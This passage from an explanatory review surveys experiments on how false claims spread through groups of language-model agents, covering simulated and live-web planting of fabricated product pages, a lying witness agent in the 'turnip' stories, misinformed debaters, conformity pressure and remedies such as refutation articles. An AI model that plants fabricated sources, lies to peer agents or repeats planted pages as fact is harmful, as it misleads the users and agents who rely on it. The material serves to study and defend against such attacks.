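The unanimity rates are close to the acceptance rates, so for most claims nearly all the receivers accepted or nearly none did. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85% of claims on average. If the five receivers had decided independently, with the same chance of accepting every claim, all five would have accepted 44% of claims (0.85⁵), but the actual figure was 81%. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 3%, and the actual figure was 43%.

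This pattern appeared even when the agents couldn't talk, although conversation could also produce it. Yu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B groups in which receivers could search but could neither talk nor keep notes. Acceptance was 85.0% and unanimity 84.8%, an even closer match than in groups with every channel open. These receivers ran on one model and read the same three search results, so they reached the same verdict separately, much as Kohli's nine judges often did. An observer who saw five agents agree about the Rowan could easily think they had persuaded one another.

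### What search adds and what conversation adds

The search-only groups were part of a larger test in which the researchers opened and closed each channel in turn. All these runs used Qwen3-8B, the fully connected network and all 540 claims.

| Open channels | Acceptance | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Conversation | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8% | 24.4% |
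| Web search | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Web search and memory | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Web search and conversation | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| All three | 84.4% | 81.7% |

Memory alone had little effect because these agents had no outside information to remember. Conversation alone convinced about a quarter of the receivers, but adding it to search raised the share convinced by only about three percentage points. The difference between conversation and search may be partly due to presentation. A message was a line or two from a numbered participant, whereas an article had a title and appeared in the prompt under "retrieved sources". The researchers did not test whether the same articles would have been as convincing if the promoter had sent them as messages.

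Other tests on Qwen3-8B also suggest that the promoter's articles caused most of the acceptance. When receivers could not publish, acceptance was 83.1%, almost the same as the 84.4% with publishing, so agents reading each other's opinions as evidence about the Rowan added very little overall. The promoter published in every round, and its articles alone could soon fill the three places in the search results. Having five promoters instead of one raised acceptance only to 88.5%. In a test without interaction, a single fabricated article among ten search results was enough for 88.1% acceptance.

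### A page that everyone reads

A shared page acts as a broadcast channel because it reaches every agent that searches for it without passing through the others. DeGroot's equation can represent it as an extra stubborn agent that every agent hears directly. Suppose each agent gives weight a to a page that supports the claim with strength z, and divides the rest as usual. The page then affects the group as a model prior does, and every agent eventually moves to z. If five agents all start at 0.1, with a = 0.2 and z = 0.9, they reach 0.49 after three rounds and 0.57 after four, regardless of who listens to whom.

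The equation still predicts too much acceptance, since every group would eventually believe every page. So does plain DeGroot averaging when conversation is the only channel, because a fully stubborn promoter should then win over all the receivers, and after ten rounds it had convinced just over a quarter. Adding a model prior b with weight c removes this problem. The group then settles at

(a z + c b) / (a + c)

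If a false claim has a prior of 0.1 and a page value of 0.9, the group settles at 0.7 when the page has three times the prior's weight, and at 0.3 when the weights are reversed. In both cases all the agents end up on the same side of 0.5, which is consistent with the high unanimity. Yu and colleagues did not fit this equation, so it only illustrates how a shared page and a shared prior could produce their results.

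In the Daley-Kendall model, a shared page adds a second way of hearing the claim. If ignorants find the page at a rate γ, their share changes at the rate

S′ = −αSI − γS

Even with no spreaders left, the second term keeps reducing S until every agent has heard the rumour, whereas a fifth of the population never hears it in the classical model. A correction threshold also protects less, because the page keeps convincing new agents even when each believer converts fewer than one other.

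The experiment cannot test this prediction about reach. Every receiver had to give its view of the claim in every round and searched for it by its exact wording, so none was ever an ignorant. On the real web, an agent has to come across the page first. With only two articles online, the insider's question had to mention the Apollo-9 by name.

### A promoter running on another model

In the main runs, the promoter and the receivers used the same model. Yu and colleagues also tested a promoter running on Qwen3-8B, a small and cheap model, with receivers running on each of the other nine models. These tests used 100 of the claims and the fully connected network.

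| Receivers' model | Qwen3-8B promoter, 100 claims | Promoter on the receivers' model, 540 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.6% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.6% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 47.2% |

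The smaller sample cannot explain the largest differences, which were drops in acceptance of 37 points for Claude Opus 5 and 22 points for GPT-5.5. It had 25 claims from each level of plausibility, nearly the same balance as the full set, and with 100 claims the standard error is at most about five points. The differences for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Opus 5 may fool its own copies more often than Qwen3-8B fools them because stronger models write more convincing falsehoods, or because agents more readily believe text from their own model, as Han and colleagues suggested. Llama 3.1 8B fits the first explanation better, because it believed Qwen's promoter more often than a promoter that was a copy of itself. Pairing every promoter with every kind of receiver would show how much each effect contributes.

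The researchers call these runs a mixed-model setting, but the five receivers in each run shared one model. The percentages show this, because a single receiver on each model would give only whole percentages over 100 claims, and a figure such as 17.6% requires several answers per claim. The runs therefore show that a claim can pass from one model to another, but not how a group of receivers on different models would respond to it.

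If models in a mixed audience judged the claims as they did here, a single Claude Opus 5 agent would keep unanimous acceptance to about 10%. But credulous members would publish supporting articles, which the Claude agent would find in its searches. It also couldn't publish a warning, since under the main rules a receiver that rejected a claim wrote nothing. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B receivers publish whether or not they accepted the claim, acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 80.4%. Few receivers in those groups rejected the claims, though, and a more sceptical model might have written more rejections for the others to find.

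### Different models on the live web

Tests on the live web give some idea of whether different models are misled by the same page. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one web page for each of 56 invented claims or terms, then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, with rates of 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the other two. The difference between models was not significant, although the test could have missed a small one.

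These averages are similar, but the models differed in which pages they found. Gemini's answers included pages on a long-established site 78% of the time, but pages on new sites submitted to Google by hand only 14% of the time. For ChatGPT, the figures were 38% and 43%. No model found pages on new sites that nobody had submitted. The models probably differed because they find and select their sources differently. A group that mixes them would therefore sometimes include an agent that had not seen the false page.

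Planted content can appear in an answer without being believed, but 73% of the answers that used or cited it gave no warning about it. Sceptical wording in the question barely reduced how often the content appeared, from 31% of answers with neutral wording to 28%. It made warnings more common, at 41% compared with 16%. A sceptical persona might therefore do more to flag a false page than to filter it out.

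In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the sources of ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. They found that users see "different slices of the web rather than one shared web". On average, two platforms shared the equivalent of six or seven of their 20 most-cited sites. Even so, when the researchers published articles about an invented concept on nine sites that the platforms tended to cite, eight of the ten platforms cited it within a week.

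In a test of ten more invented topics with only three posts each, an average of 4.9 platforms cited each topic, with a range of zero to eight. Using several search platforms can therefore give a group some protection through source diversity, at least against a publisher who makes little effort. Yu and colleagues' simulated web lacks this protection because every search for a claim returns the same three results to every agent.

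### After the promoter leaves

To study what happens when a promoter stops posting but its articles stay online, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter from round 5 and left its articles and the receivers' notes in place. They tested only Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. At every level of plausibility, acceptance in round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of acceptance in round 5. For example, Llama's acceptance of the implausible claims fell from 50.5% to 49.8%. Acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher in runs where the promoter stayed active.

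DeGroot averaging predicts that the false claim will persist, because averaging opinions that already agree leaves them unchanged. A model in which agents rely on a shared page predicts the same, since the page is still there. The persistence is evidence against any model in which believers steadily correct themselves. Deleting the articles would show whether the agents' belief still depended on them, but the researchers did not try this in the simulation.

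Liu and colleagues deleted their articles from the live web eleven days after publishing them. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages four days later. The researchers suggest that some platforms rely on stored copies or update their indexes slowly. An agent may therefore keep finding a false page after its publisher has removed it.

The false beliefs also affected later advice. For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues ended the discussion by asking each receiver to recommend three items from the relevant category, such as wristbands. Claude Opus 5 included the invented item in 15% of its answers, and Qwen3-32B included it in 76%. Letting the agents search again before answering lowered these figures by only two or three percentage points.

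### Prevention and correction

Yu and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen3-8B groups whose promoter fell silent in round 5. Two applied from the start, and two began in round 6, when most receivers already believed the claim.

| Remedy | Acceptance | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently, from the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on background pages, from the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
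| One refutation article per claim, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every receiver, from round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels probably failed because the official pages did not mention the invented thing, so even an agent that trusted those pages completely would have found nothing in them to contradict the promoter. The reminder asked agents to assess information before relying on it, but the agent that called two copied articles independent was already trying to do that.

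The refutation articles worked better because each one addressed the particular claim. A single refutation reduced acceptance by 27 points, even though the simulated web could hold as many as 30 articles supporting the claim by the end of round 5 (five from the promoter and 25 from receivers) and the search results had only three places.

Every receiver got the direct correction among its messages, so the correction did not have to compete for a place. It stated that the claim was false and told agents not to treat or share it as fact, so some of them may simply have obeyed. A mistaken notice about a true claim might have been just as effective, but the experiment had no true claims to test this. With the notice, most groups also no longer accepted the claim unanimously. All five receivers still accepted it in 10.9% of cases, which left nearly nine groups in ten with at least one member that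 could warn the others. In those groups, only about one receiver in five accepted the claim on average.

CCTV's programme about the Apollo-9 wristband was a similar public correction. The Star reported that some users were still getting recommendations for the wristband a day later, although most chatbots soon changed their answers to say that it was not a real product. Most false product pages receive far less correction than this claim, which national television and many news reports had exposed.

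## Groups in which each agent holds different evidence

One false web page can mislead a whole group when every agent reads it. Agents that consult different sources are less likely to share such an error, but each then depends on the others for most of what the group knows. They have to tell one another what they found and judge reports they cannot check.

### Facts that stay private

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether each agent tells the others what it alone knows. Their test set, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks based on the "hidden profile" experiments of social psychology. In these tasks, the facts given to every agent point to a wrong choice, and the right choice becomes clear only when the agents combine the facts given to each one separately.

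In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate to. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill but not the driveway. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
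- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

None of these facts rules out a destination by itself. The first two together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest the tunnel is blocked, which leaves North Hill as the only destination.

Averaging opinions cannot solve such a task, because the average always stays within the range of the group's starting beliefs. The agents have to exchange facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates the question of whether a channel, such as probabilities or facts, can carry the evidence a group needs from the question of whether the agents use that channel when it can.

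Li and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation, without telling the agents that their information differed. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts. On three of the tasks, the groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people with all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

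The agents could combine facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent post everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked less well, producing 46.7% accuracy on three tasks.

A lighter routine, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, also worked. After two rounds, the agents summed up and voted. Accuracy was between 73% and 80% for the three models tested. The size of the gain is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash's baseline was 17.3% in this test, but it had been right 55% of the time across all 65 tasks.

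Telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. GPT-4.1 agents tended to do worse in larger groups, with 51.4% accuracy in groups of three and 2.3% in groups of seven, though each of the larger sizes was tested on only five tasks.

Newer models may share more readily. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents running on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, communicated when given an optional message board and no instruction to use it. HiddenBench also requires an agent to realise that a fact it finds unimportant is unknown to the others.

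### A turnip, five witnesses and one liar

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, removed the problem of undisclosed facts by making every agent put its testimony on a public board. They could then study what happens when one testimony is false. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves several times and five agents each see part of what happens. In one story, the object is a turnip:

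| Agent | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| Amelia | The turnip went from the pantry to the blue box |
| Ella | It started in the pantry, then went to the blue box |
| Mason | It started in the pantry, and later went from the blue box to the green bottle |
| Hannah | It went from the blue box to the green bottle, then to the pantry |
| Lucas | It went from the green bottle to the pantry |

Lucas saw the last move but cannot know that it was the last. Mason can supply the start and the middle move, and either Amelia or Ella can supply the first move. If these three agents combine their reports so that each move begins where the previous one ended, they can work out that the turnip ended up in the pantry. The agents other than the key witness (here Hannah) had to combine three views in this way in half of the stories, and only two in the other half.

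Each group ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok 4.5, and its agents had no distinct personalities, so they differed only in their evidence. They first judged alone, then read the testimony, then held three rounds of discussion. Every group went through each story twice. In the honest version, all five told the truth. In the deceptive version, the only change was that the key witness lied about where the object ended up. Hannah, for example, claimed that the turnip had gone back to the green bottle after reaching the pantry.

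Yan and colleagues counted the votes of the other four agents and required three to agree for a majority. They ran each version 360 times across the three models.

| Final result | All honest | Key witness lies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No consensus | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |

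When the witness lied, the agents agreed on a false answer in about half of the failures and reached no consensus in the other half. Grok 4.5 recovered the truth most often in the honest version and least often in the deceptive one, a drop of 79 percentage points. How well a group combines honest evidence therefore poorly predicts how it will handle a lie.

Agents with only their own observations voted "unknown" more than three quarters of the time. After they had read the testimony, but before any discussion, the gap between the honest and deceptive versions was about 85% of its final size. Discussion then strengthened whichever answer the testimony had favoured, raising the share of true majorities by 10.8 points in the honest version and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in the deceptive one.

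The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates how badly the agents reasoned. Exactly two agents saw the last real move in each story. Yan and colleagues checked that every lie left two coherent accounts. One ended at the true location and assumed that the key witness was unreliable, and the other ended at the false location and assumed that the other witness was unreliable. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, but not which one. An agent that found both accounts equally plausible should have answered "unknown", so a group without consensus may have judged the evidence correctly. The 43% of groups that settled on the false location failed more clearly.

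The most damaging lie was an invented extra move like Hannah's. It supposedly happened after everything Lucas had seen, so none of his observations contradicted it. The least damaging was a claim that an old private report had arrived after the last move, possibly because such a report has a sender in the group who knows what it was based on.

### How the lie outlasted the liar

Yan and colleagues examined the public statements of the three agents who had not seen the last move. These agents referred to the liar and the honest witness about equally often, so they had not overlooked the true report. But they adopted the false testimony in 70.7% of statements, compared with 25.4% for the true one.

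This does not necessarily mean that language models prefer falsehoods. The question was where the object ended up, and every lie made the false location look like the more recent one. In each story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object in that false location. For example, Mason had last seen the turnip in the green bottle, so his truthful report seemed to support Hannah's lie.

False testimony also travelled further. Of the agents whose first-round statements drew only on the true testimony, 83% had picked up the false one by the second round, while 38% of those that drew only on the false testimony had picked up the true one. In third-round statements that carried only one of the two, the false testimony was an average of 2.66 steps from its source and the true testimony 1.33. Honest agents had become spreaders in Daley and Kendall's sense, though some repeated the false testimony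 without endorsing it.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it left without giving any evidence, the remaining four agents found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they found the truth in only 37, so the lie did harm beyond the loss of the witness's evidence. About 70% of the agents that referred to the false testimony adopted it, even though the witness was no longer there.

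The agents still saw the false testimony on the board in every round, just as agents in the web experiments could still find a silenced promoter's articles. This test therefore does not show whether the false belief would have survived if the testimony had been removed.

Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had no evidence. When the observers only read the finished discussion, most of them chose the true location in 32 runs and the false one in 18. The four honest participants had a majority for the true location in 31 of these runs and for the false one in 51. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but true majorities also fell. The observers mainly replaced false consensus with uncertainty. If the evidence left two possibilities open, that was an improvement, even though the group did not find the true location more often.

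### Complementary and redundant evidence

When agents have different sources, their evidence can be complementary, where each holds a piece that no other agent can check, or redundant, where several can check the same fact independently. Both count as source diversity, but a false report affects the two kinds of group differently.

Suppose someone has planted a shop listing and customer reviews for the Apollo-9, but the company register has no entry for its maker. Three agents investigate, and the third gives a false report.

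| Evidence | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 (false report) | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | A shop lists it | Customers have reviewed it | Its maker is registered | Genuine |
| Redundant | Its maker is not registered | Its maker is not registered | Its maker is registered | Fake |

In the complementary group, the two honest reports are accurate and consistent with the false one, so the agents have no reason to check again. In the redundant group, two honest reports contradict the false one, which leaves it in the minority and shows the agents that a report may be wrong.

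With only two agents searching the register, the group would notice the conflict but could not tell who was right. The turnip group had a similar problem because its two witnesses disagreed. A third witness to the last move would help only if it had stayed long enough to know whether Hannah's extra move took place.

Suppose that each report is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the conclusion depends on three complementary reports all being right, the group succeeds 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. If three agents instead check the same fact and take a majority vote, they are right 97.2% of the time. With five agents, the gap widens to 59% versus 99.1%, because all five complementary reports must be right, while a majority vote still succeeds if two reports are wrong.

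The drawback of redundancy is that three agents that all search the register learn nothing about the shop or the reviews. A group can combine the two approaches by having three agents check each of three facts, which takes nine agents and succeeds 0.972³ = 91.8% of the time. This works only if the checks are independent. Golub and Jackson's theorem about accurate averaging also requires independence, and it covers redundant evidence but not pieces that agents must fit together.

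### When agents can check a claim themselves

Agents also have a limited kind of redundant evidence when they can all answer a question from what their model learned in training. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in such groups a misleading passage. One question was which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage drew attention to a different country, whose code is 856. The misinformed agents did not know that the passage might be false and had no instructions to deceive the others.

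Each group had three agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. Becker and colleagues varied how many agents received the passage and whether the group decided after debate by voting or by adopting the last speaker's answer. As a control, they took a majority vote of three separate answers with the same number misinformed. The table shows average accuracy across the three models on 114 questions about whether most people would consider an action ethical.

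| Misinformed agents | Separate answers, then vote | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 1 of 3 | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| 2 of 3 | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 43% | 47% |

With one misinformed agent, a vote without debate was almost as accurate as if nobody were misinformed, because the other two could outvote it. Debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them and lowered accuracy by nine points. With two misinformed agents, debate helped, because the third could persuade the others instead of losing the vote. On factual questions like the one about calling codes, debate made little difference with one misinformed agent (45% with debate, 46% without) but again helped with two (36% against 26%).

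Letting the last speaker decide was risky with one misinformed agent, since that agent might speak last. But in larger groups of five, which worked out what ambiguous sentences referred to, this rule was slightly more accurate on average than voting, so neither rule is safer in every setting. Accuracy under voting in these groups fell steadily, from 80% with no misinformed agents to 64% with two and 46% with five, with no sudden drop when misinformed agents became the majority.

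These results apply to particularly misleading passages, because the researchers used only questions for which two language models had confirmed that the passage supported a wrong answer. All the misinformed agents in a group also received the same passage, so their errors were not independent.

During the debates, the two sides moved towards each other, as averaging models predict. On the ethical questions, the share of uninformed agents giving the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to between 26% and 31% in the third, depending on the model. Among misinformed agents, the share fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. The misleading passage stayed in their prompt throughout, which may have limited how far they moved, as attachment to an initial opinion does in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

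Majorities outvoted misinformed agents more often than they convinced them. In the groups of five, misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in only 10–36% of cases, depending on the model and the number of uninformed agents. Having more uninformed agents clearly raised this rate only with Llama, from 15% with two to 36% with four.

Misinformed agents were also less persuasive at first than others who disagreed. After the first turn on the ethical questions, an uninformed agent switched to a misinformed agent's answer 20–25% of the time, but switched to the answer of a dissenter that had seen no passage 48–50% of the time. This difference disappeared by the next turn. In the turnip stories, by contrast, agents adopted the false testimony more readily than the true testimony.

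Redundancy could explain the contrast, because agents can compare a doubtful answer about ethics with their own judgement but have no independent knowledge of where a fictional turnip went. But the two experiments also used different models, and only one included a deliberate liar. Repeating the turnip stories with more witnesses to each ending would test the explanation directly.

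## Trust, memory and repetition: where agents differ from people

DeGroot, Daley and Kendall modelled people but left out much of human psychology to keep the mathematics simple. In DeGroot's model, agents never change how much they trust one another and remember only their current belief. In Daley and Kendall's model, nobody forgets a rumour, and hearing it again never makes anyone more likely to believe it. Psychologists have measured how people depart from these assumptions. Language-model agents also depart from them, but not always in the same direction.

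### How many voices it takes

With fixed trust weights, an opinion's influence on an agent grows in proportion to the number of neighbours who hold it. If an agent gives each neighbour a weight of 0.1, one dissenting neighbour moves it a tenth of the way towards the other opinion, and five move it halfway.

People respond less evenly as the majority grows. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after one or more actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), participants answered wrongly 2.8% of the time against one actor, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Adding more actors had little effect.

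Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's conformity experiment for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked its less preferred word. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word when ten participants had picked it than when choosing alone.

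| The participants' word | Average rise |
|---|---|
| One the model had often given itself | 49 points |
| A new word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A new word with partly the same meaning | 24 points |
| A new word with a different meaning | 0 points |

For words the model already used, a single participant produced a rise of 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. The effect therefore appeared with fewer participants than in Asch's experiment, and it also levelled off. But several words can fit a blank, so choosing another one is not an error. The new words with a different meaning are the closest match to Asch's plainly wrong lines, and the models did not conform to them at all.

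This pattern resembles the bounded-confidence model, in which agents ignore opinions far from their own. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that a series of small, plausible steps might still lead a model to an answer it would have rejected outright.

### Tipping points

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how many peers must disagree before an agent gives up its answer. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash its supposed earlier answer to a yes-or-no question about green energy, vaccination or responsible AI, and what share of its ten peers had answered differently. As that share grew, the chance of switching rose along an S-shaped curve. Gemini usually needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it switched. GPT-4o-mini, tested only on green energy, switched at 40–50%, so a minority could be enough to change its answer.

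The tipping point also depended on the direction of the change. On a green-energy question about feelings, Gemini switched from yes to no once 63% of its peers disagreed, but from no to yes only at 93%. For questions about values, it switched from yes to no at 85% and from no to yes at 63%. A single trust weight cannot produce this asymmetry.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then placed 100 agents in ten different networks and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 80 agents started with "no", every network reached consensus, typically in four or five rounds. When 80 started with "yes", the fully connected network never reached consensus, while a lattice in which agents heard only their near neighbours always did, in about five rounds. DeGroot's equation predicts that the fully connected network will agree fastest.

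The tipping points can explain the deadlock. On this question, agents needed about 95% disagreement to switch from no to yes and 55% to switch from yes to no. In the fully connected network, each no agent saw 81% disagreement and each yes agent saw 20%, so neither group saw enough to switch. In a lattice, some neighbourhoods are by chance more lopsided than the whole group, and switching can start there.

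### Who is speaking

DeGroot's trust matrix can give speakers different weights, but a speaker's weight cannot depend on who else is in the conversation. Among people, a speaker's influence does depend on who else is present. In Asch's experiment, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues found that people conformed much less to a wrong majority from another group than to one from their own.

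Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tried both variations on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model the answers of seven scripted peers, using only questions the model had answered correctly alone. The groups were defined by arbitrary colour, by whether members were AI systems or humans, or by model family.

| Wrong majority | People who conformed | Models that conformed |
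|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 32% | 13.3% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% |
| No group labels, one correct ally | 5.5% | 14.1% |

The human figures come from the earlier studies, which used different tasks, so the pattern is more informative than the levels. Group labels moved models in the same direction as people, but less strongly. On average, an ally did not help the models resist the group. The largest models conformed slightly less with one ally, while small and medium ones mostly kept the wrong answer until the allies approached a majority. Earlier results were mixed. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), conformity generally changed sharply when one of six peers disagreed with the others, but Qwen2 72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9%.

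A correct ally from outside the model's group increased conformity from 16.7% to 21.4% when the mistaken majority belonged to that group. DeGroot's equation would need a negative weight to represent this. In a mixed group, the agent best placed to notice an error may therefore make others more likely to accept it by objecting.

Soffer and colleagues changed only the label on the majority, so the effect of model family they found bears on the question that Han and colleagues left open. Models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it was labelled as their own family and 6.9% when it was labelled as GPT. Only the GPT result differed significantly from the result for an unlabelled majority, so the bias was mainly distrust of outsiders. Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. The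 strongest current models may therefore show little of this bias, but Soffer and colleagues did not test them.

Models adopted a wrong answer more often when it was attributed to experts than to other language models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, that nine others had all given the same answer to a reading question. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it 36.5% of the time if the nine were described as experts and 16.0% if they were described as other language models. Alone, the models were wrong 10–12% of the time, so the expert label added about 25 percentage points and the language-model label about five. The study involved no real experts, and any agent could claim to be one.

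Asking agents whom they trust may not reveal how much weight they actually give each source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but chose the algorithm more often when both had performed equally well.

There is less evidence on stated confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has agents give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10. It warns that other agents may ignore or misuse the scores, and uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to interpret them. Isolation also seems to matter. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, though the effect's strength varied between models and tasks.

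An agent can also conform publicly without changing its mind. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of the agents in each group a private objection to a policy and a false impression of what the others thought. Between 55% and 65% of GPT-4o-mini agents conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40. The prompts told them to try to fit in, so the rate does not measure how often they would conform without that instruction. DeGroot's equation cannot represent this kind of consensus, because it treats what an agent says as what it believes.

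### People and agents on the same task

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and those with larger rewards carried a greater risk from a predator. Players chose alone at first, then in pairs, with the midpoint of the two choices deciding the outcome for both.

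People and agents both moved towards their partners, but the fitted weight on the partner's outcome was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. People also adjusted their choices in response to their partner's last move, while agents showed no detectable reciprocity. In this respect, DeGroot's fixed weights describe the agents better than the people. The agents had been given cautious, neutral or bold personas, which may have made them less flexible.

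In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain stated their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from the same starting view. The models changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, which resembles the averaging in DeGroot's model. The study tested how well the models imitate people, so it does not show how the models would revise their own beliefs.

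Agents can also revise their trust when they have evidence about a partner. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios specified all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models ranged from 56.5% to 81.5%, often because they were too cautious. In one set of 32 cases where checking was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29.

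If agents revised their trust this way in ordinary conversation, an agent that repeatedly invented facts would gradually lose influence, which cannot happen under DeGroot's equation. But the other agents would first have to notice the errors. The scenarios described how each partner behaved and what feedback meant, whereas agents in a group chat usually have to work this out themselves.

### What tipping points do to a mixed group

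Tipping points change the forecast for a group that mixes models. Suppose half the agents in a large, fully connected group switch their view when more than 45% of the others disagree with them, and the other half switch only when 75% do. These thresholds are close to those for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Suppose also that 60% of the agents in each half accept a false claim.

The easily swayed agents that reject the claim see 60% disagreement and switch, which raises acceptance to 80%. That is enough to make the resistant agents switch too, so everyone accepts the claim. A group of only resistant agents would have stayed split at 60 to 40. DeGroot averaging with equal influence would also have kept the group's average at 0.6.

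The same process can also lead the group to reject a false claim. If only 40% of each half accept the claim at the start, the easily swayed believers switch first, overall acceptance falls to 20%, and the resistant believers then switch too. Adding easily swayed agents therefore strengthens whichever majority already exists. This calculation is only an illustration, because the tipping points were measured using opinion questions put to two small, older models.

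### What an agent carries forward

In Daley and Kendall's rumour model, stiflers, who know the rumour but no longer spread it, never forget it. DeGroot agents remember only their current belief, so two agents with a belief of 0.6 and the same trust weights behave identically, even if one has just read a refutation and the other has never looked for one.

People forget gradually and can remember things that never happened. For example, many people believe that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. A false memory that many people share is called a "Mandela effect" after this error.

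A language model's training normally stays fixed while it works as an agent, so whatever the agent learns from a conversation has to survive as text:

- **Its own earlier messages** remain in the context, where the agent rereads them. They can preserve a correct objection, but also a mistake.
- **Summaries** replace older text when the context becomes too long. A summary can drop a false claim, or keep the claim and drop the doubts about it, as happened in the AI Village.
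- **Stored notes** outlast the session. They can carry a warning or a false belief into the next one.

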